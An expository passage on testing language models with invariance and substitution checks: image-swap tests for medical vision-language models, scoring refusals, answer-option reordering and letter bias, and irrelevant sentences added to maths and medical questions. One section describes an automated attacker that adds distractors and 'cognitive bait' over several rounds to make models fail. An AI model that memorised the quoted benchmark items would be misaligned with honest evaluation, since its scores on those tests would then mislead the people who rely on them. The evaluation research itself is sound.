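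The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed partial-input test that a dataset contains no clues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with a trivial pattern that was visible only when both parts of the input were present. A small gap between full-input and partial-input scores is also ambiguous. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, a model scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with only the hypothesis. The premise added little because the task was too hard for the model, and the test would not show whether the model's answers depended on the premise.

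Testing the reply properly requires a substitution test. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In the same-label swap the correct answer stayed the same, and in the opposite-label swap it changed. They looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly with the original X-ray and calculated

swap specificity premium = % of answers changed by opposite-label swap − % of answers changed by same-label swap

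A model that ignores the image scores zero. A model that changes its answers at random also scores zero, because it changes them equally often under both swaps.

| Model | Correct answers kept with no image | Changed by same-label swap | Changed by opposite-label swap | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | None (declined) | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
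| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |

The premium for Gemma differs slightly from the subtraction because it includes only questions with results for both swaps.

The results for Qwen3-VL-32B support the reply. It kept almost two-thirds of its correct answers without an image, yet it clearly used the X-ray when there was one. The results for Mistral-Small-4-119B don't support it, because the model's answers changed about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. A fifth multimodal model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes to everything. Whether a model uses the image therefore has to be checked separately for each model, and its score without images isn't enough to determine this.

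Even the models that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray. Some of those cases may involve ambiguous images or wrong labels. Lotfinia and colleagues took the labels from radiology reports. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, so a perfect score is too much to expect. The systems scored between 50% and 73%.

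Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a mathematical reason why ordinary training tolerates models that ignore images. Training minimises a loss, which is a measure of how poorly the model predicts the right answers. They compare the lowest possible loss with and without the image:

lowest loss without image − lowest loss with image = I(answer; image | question)

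The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. If the question almost determines the answer, this amount is close to zero, and a model loses almost nothing by ignoring the image. Access to the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points on one of the ten kinds of material in their benchmark and by 77.3 points on another, so a model could plausibly learn to rely on images for some subjects and not for others.

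### How to score a refusal

Asadi and colleagues expect a well-grounded model to decline and ask for the image when it is missing, but ordinary accuracy counts a refusal as an error. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it had no image, so its accuracy on those questions would be zero, and a model that guessed at random would score higher.

Leaving refusals out of the calculation can also mislead. Lotfinia and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% for MedGemma-27B-text, based on the 2,297 questions with a usable answer. That is about 1,270 correct answers, or 49.9% of all 2,548 questions. Always answering No would score 52.0%, so the model beats this baseline only if questions without a usable answer are excluded.

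A compromise is to give each refusal the average score of a random guess, here half a point, which raises the model's score to 54.8%. The score then reflects how much the model could infer from the text, but it still gives no credit for recognising that the evidence was missing.

Ahmed and colleagues deal with that by reporting two error rates. Their mirage rate is the share of blank or wrong images for which the model answers as if it had the right one. Their false abstention rate is the share of valid images for which it declines to answer. Both are needed because a model that always declines has a mirage rate of zero but a false abstention rate of 100%. They trained models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated, which cut mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The training also led to false abstention on 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images across four training runs of one model.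 Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) also tests models with lookalike images, alongside blank, scrambled and missing ones.

The tester must also decide what counts as declining, because a model can mention the problem and answer anyway. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model received 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder instead of the image. It flagged the blank image on 35 questions but abstained on only four to six. In *Hearsay*, 62 of the 94 diagnoses that Claude gave the 65-year-old white man came with reasoning text that mentioned the missing image. A tester who read only the reasoning would have recorded those 62 as refusals, while hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would have received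 a disease. The tester should therefore count refusals by the final answer and record any warning separately.

The refusal rate is also uninformative if the prompt forbids refusals. The instructions for the multiple-choice benchmarks in *Mirage* required models to select exactly one answer. *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of diagnosis over several turns of conversation, includes a version of its prompt that lets the model abstain if the information is insufficient, but not just because the case is difficult. A tester who uses such a prompt both with and without the image can attribute a change in the refusal rate to the image rather than the instructions.

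## Reordering the answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change which one is correct. If aspirin is the correct treatment at position A, it is still correct at position C. Reordering is therefore an invariance test, and one of the easiest to run, because a program can reorder the options in thousands of questions without anyone having to write new text or check its meaning. The main exceptions are options that refer to others, such as "both A and B", which the tester has to leave out or rewrite.

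### Preferences for a position or a letter

A model that can't identify the correct answer still has to choose one, and its choices may lean towards a position or a letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%.

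Such a preference changes the score when the correct answers move. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, and fell to 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored much higher than llama-30B on the original test, with 67.2%, but scored 65.3% with every correct answer at A, so this reordering alone ranked llama-30B above it.

In the usual layout the first option is also option A, so a model that favours it could be responding to either the position or the letter. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and by removing the letters, so that the model had to answer with the option's text. They calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four results. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU,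 the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the differences in accuracy. Position still mattered in some models, and in two Llama-2 models the standard deviation on MMLU rose slightly without letters.

The cause can differ in other models. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) uses WMDP-Cyber, a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, to examine a model that does not generate text. The model chose the first of four options 34.8% of the time when the labels were letters and 36.1% when they were non-alphabetic symbols, so the letter A did not cause the bias toward the first option.

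A preference for one letter or position can decide the answer when a model is unsure between two options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives the example of Phi-3-mini, a small model that was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four orderings, which was correct only when "heat" was at A. In the other three, it gave "heat" 32% to 44% of the probability and the option at A the rest. The chosen letter stayed the same while the content changed, so a tester has to count flips by the content of the chosen option.

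Position bias is hard to detect in very accurate models. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba ran every ordering on four commercial models and could detect the bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Questions of judgement have no accuracy ceiling, so a large sample can reveal a small preference. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five randomly ordered options in 22.1% of 29,580 answers about escalation. The excess over the 20% expected by chance is statistically clear but only about two percentage points.

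### Shuffles, rotations and fixed letters

The simplest design puts each question's options in one new random order, so the result depends partly on which order came up. Testing every order would remove this randomness, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

As a compromise, full rotation moves each option one place along per run, with the last going to the front, until every option has appeared in every position once. This takes as many runs as there are options. It doesn't test every possible order, since the options keep the same neighbours except where the list wraps from last to first.

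A third design moves every correct answer to A, then to B, and so on, and measures accuracy for each letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, uses this design and keeps the wrong options in their original relative order.

The tester can score the runs leniently, by treating each ordering as a separate question and taking the average, or strictly, by counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every ordering. *MMBench* (2023), a test for vision-language models, introduced the strict rule for rotations of the options and called it "circular evaluation". One reason was to limit credit for lucky guesses, since four independent random guesses on a four-option question are all right only 0.4% of the time. The tester can also save some computation under this rule by dropping a question after the first failure.

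The choice of rule may have little effect on how models rank. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compares the strict rule with ordinary testing and finds broadly the same order of models. The lenient average was sometimes higher than ordinary accuracy because questions with more options, which were easier in this case, have more rotations and so count more in the average.

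### One model with scores from 60% to 100%

Two hypothetical models take a test with four options per question and the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. Both reliably answer the same 60% of the questions correctly. On the rest, one always picks A and the other picks at random.

| Measure | Picks A | Guesses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with every correct answer at A | 100% | 70% |
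| Accuracy with every correct answer at B, C or D | 60% | 70% |
| Mean accuracy over the four rotations | 70% | 70% |
| Right in all four rotations | 60% | 60.2% |
| Right in all four runs of the unchanged test | 70% | 60.2% |

Both models have a mean of 70%, which is the score to expect on an ordinary test with evenly spread answers. For each model, 10 of those points come from luck, and the mean does not show any difference between the models.

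Accuracy by letter shows how much the placement of the answers can change the score. The range is 40 points for the first model and zero for the second. A developer who reported the first model's best case would claim a perfect score for a model that can answer only 60% of the questions regardless of placement.

The share of questions that a model answers correctly in all four rotations comes closest to measuring what it knows. But this share can't explain the failures on the other 40%, and it is almost the same for a model with an extreme preference as for a model with none.

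A tester can also count how often a model picks each letter. Over the four rotations, the first model answers A 55% of the time, 30 points above an even 25%. That excess equals the share of questions on which the answer changes (40%) times the excess of A on those questions (75 points). *Bits or permutations?* gives the general rule that the overall skew in letters equals the flip rate times the skew among the questions that flip. A mild skew may therefore come from a strong preference on a few questions or a weak preference on many.

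### The MMLU shuffle study

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models on MMLU in its original order and in two random shuffles. For each shuffle they calculated

score = questions right in both the original and the shuffled test / all questions

and averaged the two results. They report that all ten models did worse on this measure than on the original test. They could hardly have done otherwise, since a question right in both versions is also right in the original. The score can equal the original accuracy but never exceed it.

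A short calculation shows how large a drop to expect from guessing alone. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses among four options. Three quarters of its guesses are wrong, so the share of questions it doesn't know is 4/3 of its error rate. It gets a quarter of these right in the original and a sixteenth right in both versions, so it loses 3/16 of them. Multiplying 3/16 by 4/3 gives

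expected drop = error rate / 4

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's original accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | Right in both | Calculated for knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| Yi-34B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 70.6% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
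| Llama-2-70B | 69.0% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

Guessing would produce most of each drop. The published scores are at most 3.6 points below the calculated ones, and partial knowledge could explain the remainder. If a model picked at random between two options, its score would fall by half its error rate rather than a quarter. The score also doesn't show whether a model prefers a letter, because a model that answers A whenever it doesn't know would get a sixteenth of those questions right in both versions, the same as one that guesses at random.

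Gupta and colleagues found the largest drops in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. They suggest that shuffling may have lowered accuracy by breaking up options listed in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Gemma-7B fell from 38.9% to 22.2% in these subjects, but the formula gives 23.6%, so the broken order can explain little of the drop.

The score is useful for discounting lucky answers, which Gupta and colleagues also wanted it to do. It is poor evidence that shuffling lowers ordinary accuracy, because it counts the answers that change from right to wrong but not those that change from wrong to right.

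### Accuracy ranges and the consistency rate

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) avoids this problem by reporting ordinary accuracy for each ordering. It places every correct answer at one letter, then at the next, and gives the lowest, highest and mean accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the gap between lowest and highest ranged from about 4 to 14 points across nine open models. The largest gap was on AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams, where Mistral Nemo 12B scored from 35.9% to 65.1%.

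They also report a consistency rate, which compares every pair of runs:

consistency rate = pairs of runs with the same answer / all pairs of runs

The result is averaged over the questions and doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. In the invented example, the model that picks A when it doesn't know the answer would score 60% over the four rotations, because its answers to those questions differ each time. The model that guesses would score 70%, because two random guesses agree a quarter of the time.

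Option order also had a large effect in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tests models from four open families. Reordering the options reduced consistency more than any other kind of change the paper compares, including changes of wording. Average consistency under reordering was 0.485 on objective questions and 0.328 on questions about beliefs and values, which have no correct answer to keep the model's choice stable.

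### Repeating the unchanged test

One objection to the strict rule is that it lowers scores because of ordinary randomness. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right, independently in every run and regardless of the order. It would get 81% of the questions right every time if tested on four orderings, and 60% if tested on ten.

The penalty grows with the number of options if the tester uses full rotation. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of comic-book understanding with up to seven options, therefore adds a more lenient measure for questions with more than four. It takes the model's most frequent answer over the rotations and counts the question as correct if that answer is right and not tied with another. A model can still get credit if it makes an occasional mistake, but a model that always picks A gets none, because each option appears in position A once and they all tie.

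A more direct reply is to run the unchanged test as many times as the reordered one. In the invented example, the model that picks A answers 70% of the questions correctly in all four unchanged runs and 60% in all four rotations, so reordering lowers its score by 10 points. Reordering doesn't change the score of the model that guesses, which is 60.2% both ways. The number of runs has to match because more runs give a random model more chances to change its answer.

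*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* compares rotating the answer options with repeating identical runs. On WMDP-Cyber, the model's answer changed on 37.4% of questions over four rotations and on 9.2% over four identical runs. About a quarter of the apparent order sensitivity was therefore ordinary randomness, which leaves 28.2 points for the order. The share was similar on the biology questions. Averaging the predictions over the four rotations also raised accuracy on WMDP-Cyber by 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 points for averaging over four identical runs.

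SCORE has a rougher control. Nalbandyan and colleagues repeated the unchanged test five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to the model's choice of words. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy, reordered | Accuracy, repeated | Consistency, reordered | Consistency, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 70.5–75.3% | 72.6–72.9% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
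| Qwen-2 72B | 59.2–68.7% | 63.7–64.0% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 34.0–46.6% | 35.8–40.9% | 58.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 38.5–52.2% | 44.4–44.9% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

Mistral Nemo's answers were less consistent when the questions were repeated unchanged than when the options were reordered, which suggests that the reordering runs used a less random setting. Subtracting one column from the other would therefore be wrong. The conclusion for Qwen-2 7B still holds, because its answers agreed far more often in the repeats than in the reordering runs, even though the repeats were probably more random.

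Llama-3.1 405B's consistency was nearly the same in both tests, so consistency alone wouldn't show that the order mattered. But its accuracy varied by 4.8 points across orderings and by 0.3 points across repeats. Random changes in the answers mostly cancel out in the accuracy, while a preference for a letter shifts the results on many questions in the same direction. Accuracy would be expected to vary somewhat more across ten orderings than across five repeats, but that can't account for a sixteenfold difference.

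A control is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which tests four small models at that setting, warns that hosted models can still vary between runs and that this may explain some of its flips. It repeated only 100 questions per benchmark. Finding no significant drop after reordering doesn't prove stability, because the test may have been too small to detect one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) addresses this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction.

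Whether to subtract the randomness depends on what the tester wants to know. For a doctor who asks a model once, a wrong answer caused by chance matters as much as one caused by option order. In that case the raw figure for all orderings is relevant, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of order sensitivity.

### Medical exams

*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models tested in 2024 on MedBench, a Chinese medical benchmark. Each multiple-choice question appears five times, with the correct answer at A, B, C, D and E in turn. Accuracy is the share of all versions the model gets right, which is the lenient average.

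The robustness score is harder to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. The first definition requires fully consistent answers when the options are shuffled. The second applies to questions with several correct options and requires the model to be right in all ten random orders.

On medical knowledge, accuracy was 0.86 and robustness was 0.94. A model can't be right in every ordering more often than it is right on average, so this robustness score must either count consistent wrong answers or cover different questions or orderings from the accuracy score. On safety and ethics, accuracy was 0.80 and robustness was 0.79, which the abstract calls "alarming inconsistency". If robustness requires right answers and both scores cover the same questions, the models were almost perfectly consistent on the questions they could answer. If it requires only consistency, their answers changed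 on about a fifth of the questions. Only the second result would be alarming, and some of those changes could be random.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to seven versions of each question from three medical benchmarks. Only one version changes the order, by moving the correct answer to D, its least common position in the original data. The others are the original, a version without letters, one with Roman numerals, one that asks for the three incorrect options, one that replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options", and an open question without options. ReAcc is the share of questions answered correctly in all seven versions, and ReCon is the share answered consistently across them.

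| Model | Mean accuracy over versions | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same mean accuracy but differ by 8.5 points on ReAcc. MedGemma-4B, a Gemma model trained on medical material, is more accurate on average than Gemma-3-4B but answers all seven versions correctly about half as often.

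However, these figures don't show that models are sensitive to order. When a model's answer differed in only one version, the cause was usually that the correct option was missing, the question asked for incorrect options, or the question was open-ended. ReAcc can't exceed accuracy on the hardest version, and some versions are harder tasks rather than the same task in another form. Replacing the correct option is a substitution test, because a new option becomes correct. Cocchieri and colleagues also ran each version only once, so ReAcc and ReCon include random variation between runs.

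Passing in every ordering doesn't prove that a model knows the subject either. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions, the three strongest models typically still got 40–50% right from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* also hid legal questions, and moved the correct answer through all four positions. The average score across positions barely differed from the score in the original order, because the clue was in the wording of the options and moved with them.

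### Swapping two diagnoses

Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, tested the effect of reordering answer options that had no letter labels. They showed four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half with metastases from cancers elsewhere. Each model had to name one of the two or answer UNSURE. In the perturbed condition, the prompt listed metastasis before glioblastoma, and the images stayed the same.

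They didn't report repeating the unchanged prompt, although they set the temperature to zero. They did test a reworded prompt that kept the two diagnoses in their original order, which provides a partial comparison. The table gives flip rates for scans made with a contrast agent and for T2 scans, which show the water content of tissue.

| Model | Contrast scan, swapped | Contrast scan, reworded | T2 scan, swapped | T2 scan, reworded |
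|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6.7% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 59.1% | 19.3% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

Swapping the diagnoses disrupted GPT-5.4 only slightly more than rewording the prompt did, and a difference of two or three points means little with 90 patients. The difference was clear for MedGemma. On T2 scans, it changed its answer about as often as a model choosing at random among the three answers, which would change 66.7% of the time.

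Reversing the order of the T2 slices also changed MedGemma's diagnosis in 48.9% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 14.4%. In a necessity test, Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice showing the tumour or the swelling around it. With the contrast scans, MedGemma still named one of the two diseases in 76.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%.

Accuracy alone would hide much of MedGemma's instability. On the contrast scans, swapping the labels changed 52 of its 88 diagnoses (two scans were too long for the model). The published percentages imply that about 21 went from right to wrong, 22 from wrong to right and 9 to UNSURE. Accuracy ended up between one point higher and nine points lower, depending on how many of those 9 had been right.

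## Inserting irrelevant information into a problem

Another kind of invariance test adds an irrelevant sentence to a problem and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Researchers often call this sentence a distractor, which is also the usual word for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.

### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced GSM-IC, a test based on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The following example is lightly reworded.

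| Version | Problem |
|---|---|
| Original | Jessica is 6 years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. How old is Jessica? |
| Altered | Jessica is 6 years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. *Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.* How old is Jessica? |

The answer to both is 24, because Claire is 18 now.

Shi and colleagues generated the irrelevant sentences from templates and varied them in three ways. A sentence could fit the problem's topic or concern something else, such as a shoe size. It could mention a stranger or a relative of someone in the problem. Its number could be similar in size to those in the problem, or far larger or smaller. Combining these variations with 100 original problems produced 58,052 altered ones. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged.

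Irrelevant sentences lowered the accuracy of two OpenAI models on a sample of 4,000 problems. With a prompt that included one worked solution, code-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4% and text-davinci-003's from 80.0% to 68.4%. Sentences that fitted the problem's topic lowered accuracy more, and code-davinci-002 scored 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones.

The 95.0% baseline is unusually high because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same prompt scored 60.3% on a broader GSM8K sample. The model may have solved some of the 100 problems by luck and would have failed them after even a harmless rewording, so the 22.6-point drop may overstate the effect of the irrelevant information itself.

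The strict rule here counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version of it, and code-davinci-002 scored 6.0%. But the sample averaged 40 versions per problem, so even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each one would score only about 13%.

### Details that seem to matter

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used additions that are harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding statements that seem relevant but require no calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

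| Model | Without the statement | With the statement | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 65%. This is consistent with comparing against Phi-3-mini's 83.7% accuracy on the full GSM8K test, a drop of 65.7 points. The templates without the added statement are a better baseline because they differ from GSM-NoOp only in that statement. Compared with those templates, the model's accuracy fell by 62.7 points, which is 78% of its baseline accuracy.

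Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question, but this did not restore the lost accuracy in most of the models whose results they highlight. They concluded that language models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, offer a narrower explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes rebuilt it and added a control set. The control problems contain neutral descriptions of the same length with the same numbers, which helps separate the effect of a misleading statement from that of a longer text. By examining the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, Qu and Gomes traced the errors to the stage that determines which operations to perform, before the model fills in the numbers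 and calculates. Adjusting a small group of the model's components by a single factor corrected about half of the failures. This suggests that the model could often solve the problem, and that the errors came from misjudging whether the extra statement called for a calculation.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Irrelevant information still affects reasoning models, though the size of the effect varies widely. These models write out long working before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice that a fact is useless. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of material to questions from 11 datasets: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are the results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students.

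| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

Random documents lowered the scores of the three large models by about 6 points each and that of the small Qwen model by almost 23. The 2025 AIME had only 30 questions, so 6 points is about two questions. The consistency across models makes pure chance less likely, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

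The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports drops of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. The 80% figure comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is the relative drop in the harmonic mean of its 11 scores. Very low values pull a harmonic mean down sharply, and one of the model's scores fell to 0.8%. With the ordinary mean, the relative drop would be 45%.

Irrelevant details in school problems still cause larger losses in some reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) tests models on problems in Bangla. Its reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while one small standard model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), lost 40.7 points, falling from 53.7% to 13.0%. LLaMA 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on one of the tests, but its baseline was just 26.4%. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the standard ones. *BanglaMATH* (2025) adds an irrelevant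 detail with exactly one number to each problem, and also concludes that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 are not robust to it.

Lee and colleagues found that when problems included irrelevant material, accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer. This may be partly because hard questions tend to need more reasoning and lead to more errors.

These results don't establish a reliable trend over time, because o1-preview's 15-point drop in 2024 and Gemini-2.5-Pro's 6-point drop came from different problems with different added information. The newest models named in these tests date from 2025, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of late 2026 is still unknown.

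### Medical questions under repeated attack

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) combined irrelevant information with other alterations. They tested 16 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each model, they sampled 100 questions it had answered correctly. An automated attacker built on a language model then altered these questions in six ways.

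| Alteration | What the attacker does | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative distraction | Adds plausible but irrelevant details, such as a relative's unrelated diagnosis | Stays the same |
| Cognitive bait | Adds three short sentences that favour a wrong answer, for example by claiming that colleagues prefer it | Stays the same |
| Choice expansion | Adds distractor options until there are eight or nine options | Stays the same |
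| Answer negation | Replaces the right option with a statement such as "none of the options are correct" | Becomes the new statement |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which medication is *not* the best | Becomes all the other options |
| Physiological impossibility | Inserts an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, and an option for reporting it | Becomes the new option |

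The first three are invariance tests and the last three are substitution tests. Only narrative distraction adds irrelevant information. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a minor rash who mentions that their father recently had a heart attack. MCML is a research centre in Munich to which several of the researchers belong, and *Gaps in the Benchmark* is its summary of the work.

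The attacker could see the model's previous answers, combine alterations and try for up to five rounds, stopping at the first wrong answer. The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had initially answered correctly. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. Pan and colleagues conclude that high scores on fixed medical tests can be misleading and may reflect superficial memorisation.

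Memorisation is only one possible reason for a rate this high. Question inversion, which caused failures in 60% of cases on average, changes the task from finding the best treatment to finding every option that is not the best. Repeated attempts also raise the rate. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of causing an error, 92% of questions would fail within five rounds.

Some failures may come from a change in the instructions. Before any attack, Pan and colleagues changed "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct". This change alone lowered the median score on MedQA from 86% to 80%, and the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35%. All the attacked questions used the new instruction, but the researchers had selected them using the old one.

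In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues made only one attempt per case. They altered 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a test designed by doctors, using narrative distraction, cognitive bait or an impossible value. The six best models failed 76% of the time on average. But the attacker chose one grading criterion that the model's first response had met and rewrote the prompt to make the model violate it. A response that violated that criterion counted as a failure even if it met all the others.

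### Failures among initially correct answers

A failure rate of 94% among initially correct answers is not an accuracy drop of 94 points. Suppose that a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. After a perturbation, 200 of those 800 answers become wrong and 90 of the 200 initially wrong answers become right. The failure rate is 200/800, or 25%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 69%, a drop of 11 points. In general,

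accuracy drop = (baseline accuracy × failure rate) − (baseline error rate × recovery rate)

The recovery rate, here 45%, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. A tester who keeps only the questions the model initially answered correctly cannot measure it.

The gap between the two figures is largest for models that guess. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 five-option questions gets about 200 right. If it guesses again, about 160 of those 200 become wrong, a failure rate of 80%. About 160 of the other 800 become right, so its accuracy stays at about 20%.

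Selection explains much less of the result on MedQA. A model with the median baseline accuracy of 86% and the median failure rate of 94% would answer only about 5% of all questions correctly both before and after the attack. Even if every initially wrong answer became right, its accuracy after the attack would be 19%. Accuracy would therefore fall by 67 to 81 points, if the 100 sampled questions were typical. This drop results from an adaptive search over six kinds of alteration, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 15.3 points that o1-preview lost to a single added statement.

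### When an irrelevant sentence changes the problem

An added sentence may change what a question means, because people normally assume that others tell them things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice included this expectation in his maxims of conversation, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises as being relevant and giving neither too little information nor too much. A reader who expects the writer to follow these maxims may reasonably conclude that the five small kiwis should be subtracted.

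The objection is stronger for some items than for others. One GSM-NoOp question is how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference for the items left after the donation. The word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, so a careful person might give the same answer. Another question is what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is much harder to defend.

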